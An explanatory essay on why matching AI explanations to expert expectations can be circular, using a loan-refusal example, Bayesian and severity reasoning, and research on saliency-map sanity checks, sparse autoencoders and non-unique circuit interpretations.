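# Validating AI explanations against prior expectations without circularity

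## What it means to check an explanation against expert expectations

Banks, insurers and hospitals use machine learning models whose workings nobody can read directly, because the rules these models learn from past cases may involve thousands or billions of interacting numbers. Reviewers therefore often ask for an explanation, meaning a statement in words, numbers or diagrams of what in the input or inside the model produced its output. A common way to decide whether to believe an explanation is to compare it with a prior expectation, which is what an expert believed about the right reasons for the output before seeing the explanation, and to accept it if the two match.

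Researchers have relied on the same check. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining models. One in three supported its method with only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

In finance, the check has some official backing. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI and financial regulation, mentions a requirement in bank capital rules that projected results be "plausible and intuitive". It adds that AI models sometimes give unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates. Regulators, audit firms and bank validators, who review models independently of the developers, routinely judge whether results are plausible. The Swiss regulator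 FINMA, for example, looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, supervisors or its audit firm, partly to assess whether the results were plausible.

AI laboratories and their outside auditors face the same problem with interpretability claims, which are claims about how a model works internally that are used as evidence in a review or audit. With language models, the explanation may be the model's own written account of its reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that these accounts tend to fit human expectations closely.

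### A loan refusal and its explanation

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default on a loan, and refuses anyone above a set threshold. In the United States, the lender must then give the applicant clear reasons or tell them that they may ask for some, as *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) sets out. So the lender runs an explanation tool alongside the model, and the tool attributes most refusals to debt relative to income. A validator accepts this explanation because she thinks any experienced credit officer would say the same. She then approves the model's reasoning on the basis of that explanation.

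The tool's output is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input (or "feature") a share of the responsibility for an output. SHAP, the most used method of this kind in finance, borrows from game theory. It treats the features as players in a team and the model's output as the team's score. For a given applicant, it compares the output with and without a feature, across many combinations of the other features, and averages the differences. The shares then satisfy a simple equation:

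output for this applicant = average output + sum of the features' contributions

Suppose the model gives the average applicant a 6 per cent chance of default and gives one refused applicant 24 per cent. SHAP divides the gap of 18 percentage points among the inputs. Debt relative to income might add 12 points, a missed payment 5 and a short time in the job 3, while savings take off 2. These contributions add up to the whole gap, a property that *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) calls local accuracy and counts among the reasons for using SHAP in credit scoring. But many other splits would also add up to 18, so the exact total doesn't prove that this one is right. A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP has to substitute other values for the inputs it leaves out, and different substitutes can give different shares.

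El-Qadi, Trocan and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts*, compared a model's explanation with expert judgment at Tinubu Square, a firm that sells opinions on companies' credit risk. They trained a model to predict which companies, mainly French ones, would go out of business within a year, and ranked its inputs with SHAP. Separately, four of the firm's risk analysts each spread 100 points over the inputs by importance. SHAP ranked a profitability ratio first, but three analysts gave it no points and the fourth gave it five. Only one input, a measure of whether a company can meet its short-term debts, ranked high on both lists. SHAP may have misdescribed the model, the model may have learned something false about companies, or the analysts may have missed something true.

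### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, usually because it fits what they already believe. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers in natural language processing often confused the two and should evaluate faithfulness explicitly and separately from plausibility.

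An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Developers can attach a text generator to a model and train it on explanations that people wrote. The generator will produce convincing reasons, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

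One argument against using human judgement to measure faithfulness is that people who understood the model well enough to recognise a true account of it would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with reasons that experts wrote down in advance has a related defect, because it favours explanations that match what the model should do. Reviewers need explanations of wrong outputs as well as right ones. When a lender's model refuses someone for a bad reason, the faithful explanation names that reason, so it will look the worst to a credit officer.

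Checking whether people make better decisions when given the explanation does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random ordinary words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

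They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies and will therefore be inaccurate somewhere, so it is more useful to ask how far one can rely on it for a particular model, task or group of inputs. The field has kept the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Nauta and colleagues, for example, list them as separate properties, calling them "correctness" and "coherence". Faithfulness has proved harder to measure than to define. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring it as an open problem, because researchers can only use indirect measures, and the results can differ across tasks and models.

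### True of the model, right about the world

When the validator accepts the explanation because credit officers would agree with it, she is judging both whether the explanation is true of the model and whether the model is right about the world, in this case about who repays. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain with two links, in which the model approximates the world and the explanation approximates the model. Evidence for the first link comes from the record of the model's predictions, while faithfulness concerns only the second link.

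Either link can hold without the other. If a "sound" model is one that is right about the world, the lender could be in any of four positions.

| | Sound model | Unsound model |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | The model relies on debt relative to income, and its forecasts hold up. | The model relies on debt relative to income, but it learned from boom years and its forecasts fail in a downturn. |
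| **Unfaithful explanation** | The model forecasts well, mainly from missed payments; the tool credits debt relative to income because the two tend to rise together. | The model relies on postcodes where a large employer once closed, and its forecasts fail elsewhere; the tool credits debt relative to income. |

The validator reads and accepts the same sentence in all four cases. Nauta and colleagues make the general point that the correctness of an explanation is independent of the correctness of the prediction, and that a reader cannot separate the two by inspection. An odd-looking explanation is just as ambiguous, since either the model or the tool may be at fault.

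An expert may also reject an explanation when both the model and the explanation are sound. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. A faithful list of the model's inputs will include age, and a doctor who knows that age does not affect the disease may reject the list.

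Oh and Jin's main argument is that even a faithful explanation of a model that forecasts well does not show that the world works the way the model does. For example, a high debt-to-income ratio may accompany default because a fall in earnings causes both. The model could then forecast default well from the ratio even if the ratio doesn't cause it. Supporting a causal claim requires evidence from outside the model and its explanation, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

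### How the reasoning becomes circular

The validator starts out believing that heavy debt relative to income leads to default. The explanation matches this belief, so she accepts it as true of the model. It also gives a sensible reason for the model's refusals, so she judges the model sound, and the lender puts it into use. A year later, the lender's credit committee reviews its limits on borrowers' debt, and somebody points out that the approved model also ranks debt relative to income first, which makes the validator's original belief look like a finding.

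Practitioners do reason this way. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, one of whom recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal. In one, a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the other it counted against refusal. The data scientist thought the prediction deserved trust with the first explanation but not with the second, even though the model and its prediction were the same in both cases. Haufe and colleagues warn that the last step, in which the belief gains strength, can become a "circular reinforcement of wrong beliefs" when people adapt their judgement to incorrect explanations.

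The larger circularity contains a smaller one. Treating a match with credit officers' beliefs as evidence that the explanation is true of the model assumes that the officers know what causes default and that the model has learned the same pattern. The second assumption presupposes that the model is good, which the explanation was supposed to help establish. Oh and Jin make this point about any check of an explanation against outside annotations, since a match confirms the explanation only if we assume that the model already tracks the world.

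Philosophers call arguments of this type epistemically circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* applies the term to an argument that defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from the same source. In its best example, Roxanne wants to know whether her car's fuel gauge works. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. After many such observations, she decides that the gauge has been right every time. The credit officers are better placed than Roxanne because they have seen real loans go bad, which gives their belief some support of its own, but the circular argument adds nothing to that support.

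Some circular reasoning is harmless. Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, a chapter on scientific evidence, discusses radiocarbon dating, where historical records help calibrate radiocarbon dates, which in turn help check the historical ones. The two conflicted at first, and researchers traced the conflict to an assumption that past levels of carbon-14 matched present ones. They dropped the assumption and drew a correction curve. Each method could contradict the other because it had its own measurements.

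In the loan case, if the validator would have responded to an explanation she disliked by asking for a different tool, or by sending the model back until debt relative to income ranked first, then no result could have counted against the belief. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on explanations of language models, states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation and must rest on something the explanation cannot influence.

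### Three forms of circularity

In the simplest form of circularity, reviewers count the same belief twice. The validation report lists the credit officers' judgement as one reason to trust the model and the explanation's agreement with that judgement as another. If nobody has tested the explanation tool independently, the second reason mostly repeats the first. How much the agreement can add depends on how often the tool would have given the same answer anyway.

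Circularity also arises when the same experts shape the model and then judge it. Credit officers may choose the inputs or label the training cases. Developers may fix the direction of an effect in advance. For example, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* demonstrates its method on a monotone neural network, whose output can move in only one direction as a given input rises. If the lender's developers make sure that more debt can never lower the predicted risk, an explanation in which debt raises the risk may be entirely faithful to the model. But it reflects a constraint the developers imposed, so it gives no independent support to the officers' view of borrowers.

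El-Qadi and colleagues come close to recommending this arrangement. After finding that the model and analysts disagreed, they suggested building expert opinions into the data labels and the model's design. They also hoped for metrics that would score an explanation by how well it agrees with expert opinion. Both ideas have merit, and expert knowledge may well improve a model that has few defaults to learn from. But a firm that adopted both would find agreement almost everywhere and learn little from it. The original disagreement was more informative because the model had learned from data on which companies actually went out of business.

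The remaining form of circularity arises when people choose between explanations. If someone picks an explanation because it fits their expectations, that fit can no longer count as evidence for it. Different methods often explain the same prediction differently, and *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that users generally have no known correct explanation to compare them with. Of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 84 per cent said they often ran into such disagreements. In a separate study, 25 participants from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations of a model that predicted reoffending, and said which they would rely on. They based 32 per cent of their choices on a match with intuition and 33 per cent on a method's theory or publication date. One participant objected to an explanation because it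 "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". The study was small and used a single model with seven inputs, so the percentages may not apply to banks.

If the lender's developers try four tools and report only the one that puts debt relative to income first, a validator may have no way of knowing. The developers need not intend to deceive anyone, although *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* notes that a dishonest developer can use the same freedom to make a protected attribute such as race look unimportant when it decided the outcome. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations that name a change to the input that would have altered the decision, such as a higher income. It found that cherry-picked explanations could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even under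 strong assumptions about transparency. Reproducing a result by re-running the stated procedure does not prove that the developers considered nothing else. The paper therefore favours rules that fix how developers generate and report explanations before anyone has seen the results.

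## How much evidence agreement with experts provides

Agreement with experts can be weak evidence for an explanation even when nobody chose the explanation to match the experts' views. The strength of this evidence depends on how often an unfaithful explanation would also have agreed with them. It can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

The rule is simplest when beliefs take the form of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.6 is the same as odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If an explanation matches what credit officers expected, the validator's odds that it is faithful should change as follows:

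odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the explanation is faithful, divided by the probability of a match if it is unfaithful. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) illustrates the idea with a new pregnancy test. The makers try it on many women, later learn who was pregnant, and divide the share of pregnant women who tested positive by the share of other women who tested positive. A test that is positive for everyone would never miss a pregnancy, but its ratio would be 1, so its results would be worthless. An explanation tool that names debt relative to income whatever the model does also has a ratio of 1, so a match with experts is no evidence that its explanation is faithful.

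### A match in the loan case

Suppose, for illustration, that the validator starts with a probability of 0.6 that the explanation of the loan refusals is faithful. This belief is separate from the officers' prior expectation, which is about borrowers. Suppose also that faithful explanations match the officers' expectation 80 per cent of the time. They sometimes fail to match because a model can learn things that credit officers do not expect.

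Suppose 60 of 100 explanations are faithful, and that 80 per cent of faithful explanations and 70 per cent of unfaithful ones match what experts expect. Then 48 faithful and 28 unfaithful explanations match, so the probability that a matching explanation is faithful is 48 out of 76, or about 63 per cent. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.7, or about 1.14, which raises the validator's odds from 1.5 to 1.71.

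If unfaithful explanations match only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 8 and a match raises her belief to 0.92.

| | Unfaithful explanations match 70% of the time | Unfaithful explanations match 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood ratio of a match** | 1.14 | 8 |
| **Belief after a match** | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| **Belief after a mismatch** | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The officers are equally expert in both columns, and faithful explanations match them equally often. Better experts would not help much where unfaithful explanations match 70 per cent of the time, because even if every faithful explanation matched, a match would raise the validator's belief only to 0.68. If unfaithful explanations matched 90 per cent of the time, a match should slightly lower her belief, to 0.57. Unfaithful explanations could match that often if the developers had adjusted the tool to give answers that credit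 officers like.

To estimate these rates, someone has to test the tool on cases where they know whether its explanations are faithful, just as the makers of the pregnancy test had to find out who was pregnant. Without the results of such tests, a validator can only judge the tool by how sensible its explanations seem. Hahn and colleagues call this an expectation-based strategy and contrast it with the outcome-based strategy behind medical tests.

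In one simulation, people received unreliable reports about whether a single claim was true. Some trusted every source to the same moderate degree. Others trusted a source more when its report fitted what they already believed, and less when it didn't. Adjusting trust in this way made surprisingly little difference to how accurate their beliefs were. But it left some groups with members who were almost certain the claim was true and others who were almost certain it was false, even when they never communicated with each other. This did not happen when trust was fixed and there was no communication.

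In a related simulation in the CoMSES library of computational models, the expectation-based strategy could do better than a fixed guess about a source's reliability if people's background knowledge was accurate enough, but it failed systematically in unfavourable conditions. Both simulations concern testimony, so they apply to explanation tools only by analogy. Still, two validators who disagree about the dangers of debt could easily end up disagreeing about the tool after reading the same explanation.

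### Choosing among several tools

Developers who try several tools and report one that matches are more likely to find a match, even if none of the tools is any good. If they try five independent, unfaithful tools, each with a 30 per cent chance of matching the officers' expectation, the chance that none matches is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The chance that at least one matches is therefore about 83 per cent.

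If the developers had named one tool in advance, a match would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.3, or 2.7, and would have raised the validator's belief from 0.6 to 0.80. Selecting a matching tool afterwards makes the evidence much weaker, as the simple case in which the five tools are either all faithful or all unfaithful shows. Faithful tools describe the same model, so they may all match or miss together, in which case the chance of at least one match is still 80 per cent and the ratio is 0.96. If they match independently, the chance is almost 100 per cent and the ratio is 1.2. The validator's belief therefore ends up between 0.59 and 0.64, close to where it started.

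Real tools are often variants of one another, which makes the selection less harmful. Five versions of SHAP that always agreed would have the same 30 per cent chance of a false match as one version. Reporting all the results would also help. If the validator learned that one tool had matched and four had not, she would have good evidence against the tools, because that result would occur 36 per cent of the time with five independent unfaithful tools and less than 1 per cent of the time with five independent faithful ones.

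Statisticians have long known that the same problem arises when researchers search for significant results. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) imagines researchers who compare adolescents who were and were not breast-fed as infants on 20 outcomes, such as diabetes and psychological problems, and report only the most striking difference. Each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, but the chance of at least one among the 20 is about 64 per cent.

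Mayo argues that the strength of a result depends on how well the procedure that produced it guards against error, and that searching through many results makes the procedure worse at this, even if the reported result is the same as it would have been without the search. An explanation doesn't show whether the developers tried one tool or many, so the validator needs to know how they arrived at it.

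### Why a mismatch is ambiguous

A mismatch makes the validator less confident that the explanation is faithful, but it doesn't show what went wrong. She expected a match because she assumed that the tool describes the model correctly, that the model has learned what leads to default, and that the officers know this too. A mismatch means that at least one of these assumptions is probably false.

Philosophers associate this problem with the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that scientists always test a theory together with other assumptions. When a prediction fails, as the philosopher John Worrall puts it, logic guarantees only that at least one of the premises is false. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not follow the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. They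 worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune.

In the loan example, where unfaithful explanations match 70 per cent of the time, a mismatch leaves the validator with a belief of 0.50 that the tool has correctly described something the officers did not expect. If it has, the model may have learned a false pattern or found a real one that the officers had missed. El-Qadi and colleagues faced the same question when SHAP and the risk analysts disagreed.

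Mayo considers a rule under which a researcher answers every failed prediction by adding an assumption that saves the theory, much as a validator might blame the tool for every mismatch. A researcher who follows this rule can never conclude that the theory is false, so the theory's good fit with the data is no evidence for it.

Blaming an instrument can still be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) discusses the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much the sun's gravity bends starlight. One set of images from Brazil appeared to contradict Einstein's prediction. The astronomers rejected those images, arguing that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Mayo defends their decision, while the philosopher Hudson argues that they had legitimate reason to doubt that the images were unreliable. The dispute is rightly about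 the evidence for the damage. A validator who blames the explanation tool likewise needs evidence of a fault in the tool, beyond her dislike of its answer.

### Using the same knowledge to build and to confirm

Lenders may use credit officers' knowledge to build a model and then cite the officers' agreement as a reason to trust it. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether evidence that helped to build a theory can also support it. They call evidence "use-novel" for a theory that was not built to fit it.

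Evidence can support a theory that was built to fit it, though on the strictest view it never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to that view from Colin Howson. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The draws suggested this hypothesis, and they also support it very well.

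Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, keeps the idea behind use-novelty but distinguishes two kinds of support. Suppose a nineteenth-century physicist accepts that light is a wave and wants to know the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. She shines the light through two slits, measures the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculates the wavelength. Her measurements strongly support that value for anyone who accepts the wave theory, but they do not support the theory itself, because she had to assume it to make the calculation.

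Worrall contrasts this with the claim that God created the world in 4004 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. Fossils give someone who already believes in such a creation a reason to prefer this version of it, but they give nobody else a reason to believe in it. The support in both cases is conditional on a general theory, but only the wave theory had independent evidence in its favour.

On this view, it doesn't matter when the evidence was discovered. Astronomers knew about an irregularity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but it still counted strongly for his theory because he had not needed it to construct the theory. So credit officers' long-standing knowledge could also support an explanation, provided that nobody used it to produce the explanation. Suppose the lender's developers adjust the values that SHAP substitutes for missing inputs until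 debt relative to income ranks first. If one already accepts that some setting of SHAP describes the model faithfully, the officers' opinion may then favour the chosen setting over others, but it doesn't support that assumption.

Mayo thinks use-novelty is the wrong requirement and a test should instead be "severe". A claim passes a severe test if the evidence fits it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. Her paper's main example comes from her critics Hitchcock and Sober. A woman named Marsha measures her desk with a tape measure and concludes that it is 150 centimetres long, give or take one. She based her conclusion on the reading, so the two were bound to fit. But a careful person with a tape measure rarely gets the length wrong, so her conclusion has passed a severe test. Mayo argues that people who require use-novelty confuse the chance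 that a procedure will produce some fitting claim with the chance that it will produce a fitting claim that is false.

Hitchcock and Sober objected that, on one reading, every claim built from the data fails the severity requirement, including Marsha's, and on another reading none of them do. Mayo replied that both readings leave out the rule the researcher used to reach the claim. Marsha's rule seldom leads to false conclusions, whereas searching 20 outcomes for a striking difference often does.

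In simple cases, a test's severity is one minus the chance that a false claim would pass it. For the loan explanation, severity is 0.90 if unfaithful explanations match 10 per cent of the time and 0.30 if they match 70 per cent of the time. If the developers try five tools that each match 30 per cent of the time when unfaithful, and report any match, severity is only 0.17. Unlike Bayes' rule, severity does not require the validator to say how probable the explanation was beforehand.

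### Double use in climate models

In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) defend double use, which means using the same data to adjust a model and to confirm it, on Bayesian grounds. Climate scientists do not know exactly how strongly aerosols (small particles from sources such as industry) cool the planet, so they adjust this quantity in their models until the results fit past temperatures. Many of them hold that only separate data can then raise confidence in the model.

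Steele and Werndl point to a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann that used one temperature record both to compare two types of climate model and to narrow the likely range for the cooling effect of aerosols. One type included natural and human influences on the climate, and the other included only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann tried many values for the aerosol effect and for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. All the versions that fitted best included natural influences, so the record favoured that type of model.

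This is legitimate under Bayes' rule because a type of model does not get full credit for its best version. The probability of the data under a type of model is a weighted average over all its settings:

P(data | type of model) = sum over settings of P(data | setting) × P(setting | type of model)

The average gives more weight to settings that were more plausible beforehand. A type of model that fits the data well under one odd setting but badly under all the others will have a low average. The calculation uses the data once to identify both the better settings and the better type of model. A validator who judged SHAP this way would consider its results under every plausible choice of substitute values, and would give little weight to the expected ranking if it appeared under only one of them.

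The same philosophers have explored the limits of the defence. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, found that parts of the case against double use hold under some statistical methods, such as cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, sets out conditions under which a successful prediction supports a tuned climate model more than a fit to data its builders had already used does.

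The developers constrained the loan model so that more debt could never lower the predicted risk. All three positions imply that this model's agreement with the officers does not support the officers' belief about debt. For Worrall, this is because the developers put that belief into the model. For Mayo, it is because the model would have agreed with the officers even if they were wrong. On a Bayesian analysis, the agreement is equally probable whether they are right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

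The positions do differ on the loan records that the lender used to fit the model. Worrall would say that the records support this version of the model for someone who already accepts the general approach. Steele and Werndl would add that the records can favour one general approach over another. On both views, the officers' agreement adds no support beyond what it provided when the developers used it.

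### Counting prior knowledge once

A validator should still consider what experts know, because ignoring credit officers' experience of real loans, for example, would discard information. The economist John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a hypothesis is stronger when both earlier knowledge and the new data support it.

Bayes' rule also needs a starting belief. For the tool whose unfaithful explanations match only 10 per cent of the time, a match has a likelihood ratio of 8. A validator who starts at 0.6 ends at 0.92. If she had good reason to start at 0.1, perhaps because the tool had often failed on similar models, the same match would take her only to 0.47. Treating the two cases alike would ignore what she knew about the tool.

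The defence no longer applies when the same knowledge is used twice. Steele and Werndl describe a detective who finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair at a murder scene and concludes that the most likely killer is a rich lady visiting the manor. The earring and hair are already part of his reason for suspecting her, so if he then cites them as further confirmation, he counts them twice. In Bayesian terms, he multiplies by the same likelihood ratio twice, which is correct only for two independent pieces of evidence.

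The validator would make this mistake if she settled on 0.92 because the explanation agreed with the officers, and then counted that agreement again as a separate point in the explanation's favour. Multiplying by 8 a second time would take her to 0.99 without any new evidence.

She could also make it by reading 20 explanations from the same tool. With a likelihood ratio of 1.14 for each match, 20 independent matches would raise her belief from 0.6 to 0.96. But if the tool cites debt relative to income in every refusal because of a single design fault, the matches are not independent. After the first one, she learns almost nothing from the other 19 about whether the tool is faithful.

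Double counting is hard to undo afterwards. Steele and Werndl suggest asking what one would have believed without the evidence, though they admit it is unclear how to construct such a belief. Worrall calls the exercise "extremely tricky". The validator can avoid this exercise by writing down her starting belief, and what the officers expect, before anyone runs the explanation tool.

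## How explanations come to match expectations without being true

Unfaithful explanations can match what experts expect when a tool's output barely depends on the model, or when many explanations fit the model equally well and someone picks one they like. They can also match because developers have trained the model to give acceptable reasons, or because a language model writes the explanation from its own general knowledge.

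### Tools that barely respond to the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images. It highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. If a model labels a photograph "bird", most people expect the map to highlight the bird, and with many methods it does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the map would still highlight the bird if the model had learned nothing.

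A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. After each step they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. One of the networks, the photograph classifier Inception v3, could only guess by the end, so a map that described what it had learned should have changed completely.

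The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Maps from GradCAM did change, as did maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible even after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But these maps also show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, and that information disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, which someone looking only for the bird would have missed.

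In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. On handwritten digits, the Guided Backpropagation map still highlighted most of the digit, and a reader could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

Explanations can match expectations partly because of how they are calculated. Gradient × input makes its map by multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. If a white digit sits on a black background whose pixels have a value of zero, only the digit can appear in the map, whatever the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. People expect an object's outline to matter, so a method that traces outlines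 will meet their expectations for any model, and the likelihood ratio of a match will be close to 1.

Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that DeepLift SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, responds to random weights, so a lender that uses SHAP need not have this problem. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the images. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. A method that fails on one dataset may work on another, so a reviewer learns most by running the test on the model and data under review.

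The validator in the loan case could use the shuffled-label test. The developers would shuffle the repayment records among past borrowers, retrain the model and run SHAP again. The retrained model could not have learned what leads to default. If debt relative to income still came first in most refusals, that ranking in the original explanation would be poor evidence of what the original model had learned.

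### Readable features in random language models

A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, a newer and popular tool for studying which concepts a language model represents internally. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers transform step by step. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each component, or "latent", will correspond to one concept, such as legal language or missed payments.

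An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers usually have a language model read passages in which a latent is active and describe what the passages have in common. They then score the description. In one scoring method, a language model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

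In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights, including Pythia's own weights before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random list of numbers each time a token appeared, so there was nothing consistent to describe. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and used the language model Llama 3.1 to write and score the descriptions.

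In the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

A network with random weights can have readable latents because it still treats each token consistently. The word "loan" enters as the same list of numbers every time, and the random weights transform it the same way. A latent can therefore be active on "loan" in a network that has learned nothing about loans. The description "active on the word loan" is accurate, but the pattern comes from the text, not from training. Heap and colleagues used small artificial examples to show that random layers can preserve this kind of structure in their input and may sharpen it.

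Another measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random versions, they remained tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues reject a high average score as proof that the latents reflect something the model learned, but they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They studied only one family of models, and they cite earlier work in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

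An auditor who is impressed by a thousand sensible descriptions of a model's latents might have been equally impressed by descriptions of a randomized copy of the model. Running the same procedure on such a copy is a simple null control that would show how much weight she should give the original descriptions.

### Many explanations that fit one network

Even when an explanation depends closely on the model, others may fit just as well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm a network runs, and often assume there is only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough for an exhaustive search.

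One network had learned a function called XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A stairway light with a switch at each end works in this way. There are several ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "A without B" and for "B without A", and answer 1 if either holds. The intermediate steps differ, but the answers are always the same:

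| A | B | Output | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who knows only the output cannot tell which method a network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is supposed to identify the method by looking inside the network, and Méloux and colleagues tried the field's two main strategies.

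One strategy is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that does the whole job by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it calculates. The XOR network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, but it contained 85 circuits that gave perfect answers. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network that behaves like it. Researchers test a match by changing a value inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Passing this test is much harder than looking plausible, but the test still did not single out one explanation.

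The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the set to one either.

These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

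If an explanation predicts what the model will do and helps engineers control it, an engineer with a specific task may not need to care how many other explanations also fit. This matters more to a validator who approves a model because its reasons look right, since she would be approving one of many possible accounts of those reasons. She can ask whether anyone looked for other explanations, and which ones passed the same test.

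### Choosing between tools that disagree

With feature attributions, reviewers can see the choice directly, because different tools often give different answers. Krishna and colleagues measured how different, using six methods on several models and datasets. One of their measures takes the most important features in each of two explanations and counts the overlap:

feature agreement = number of top features in common ÷ number of top features compared

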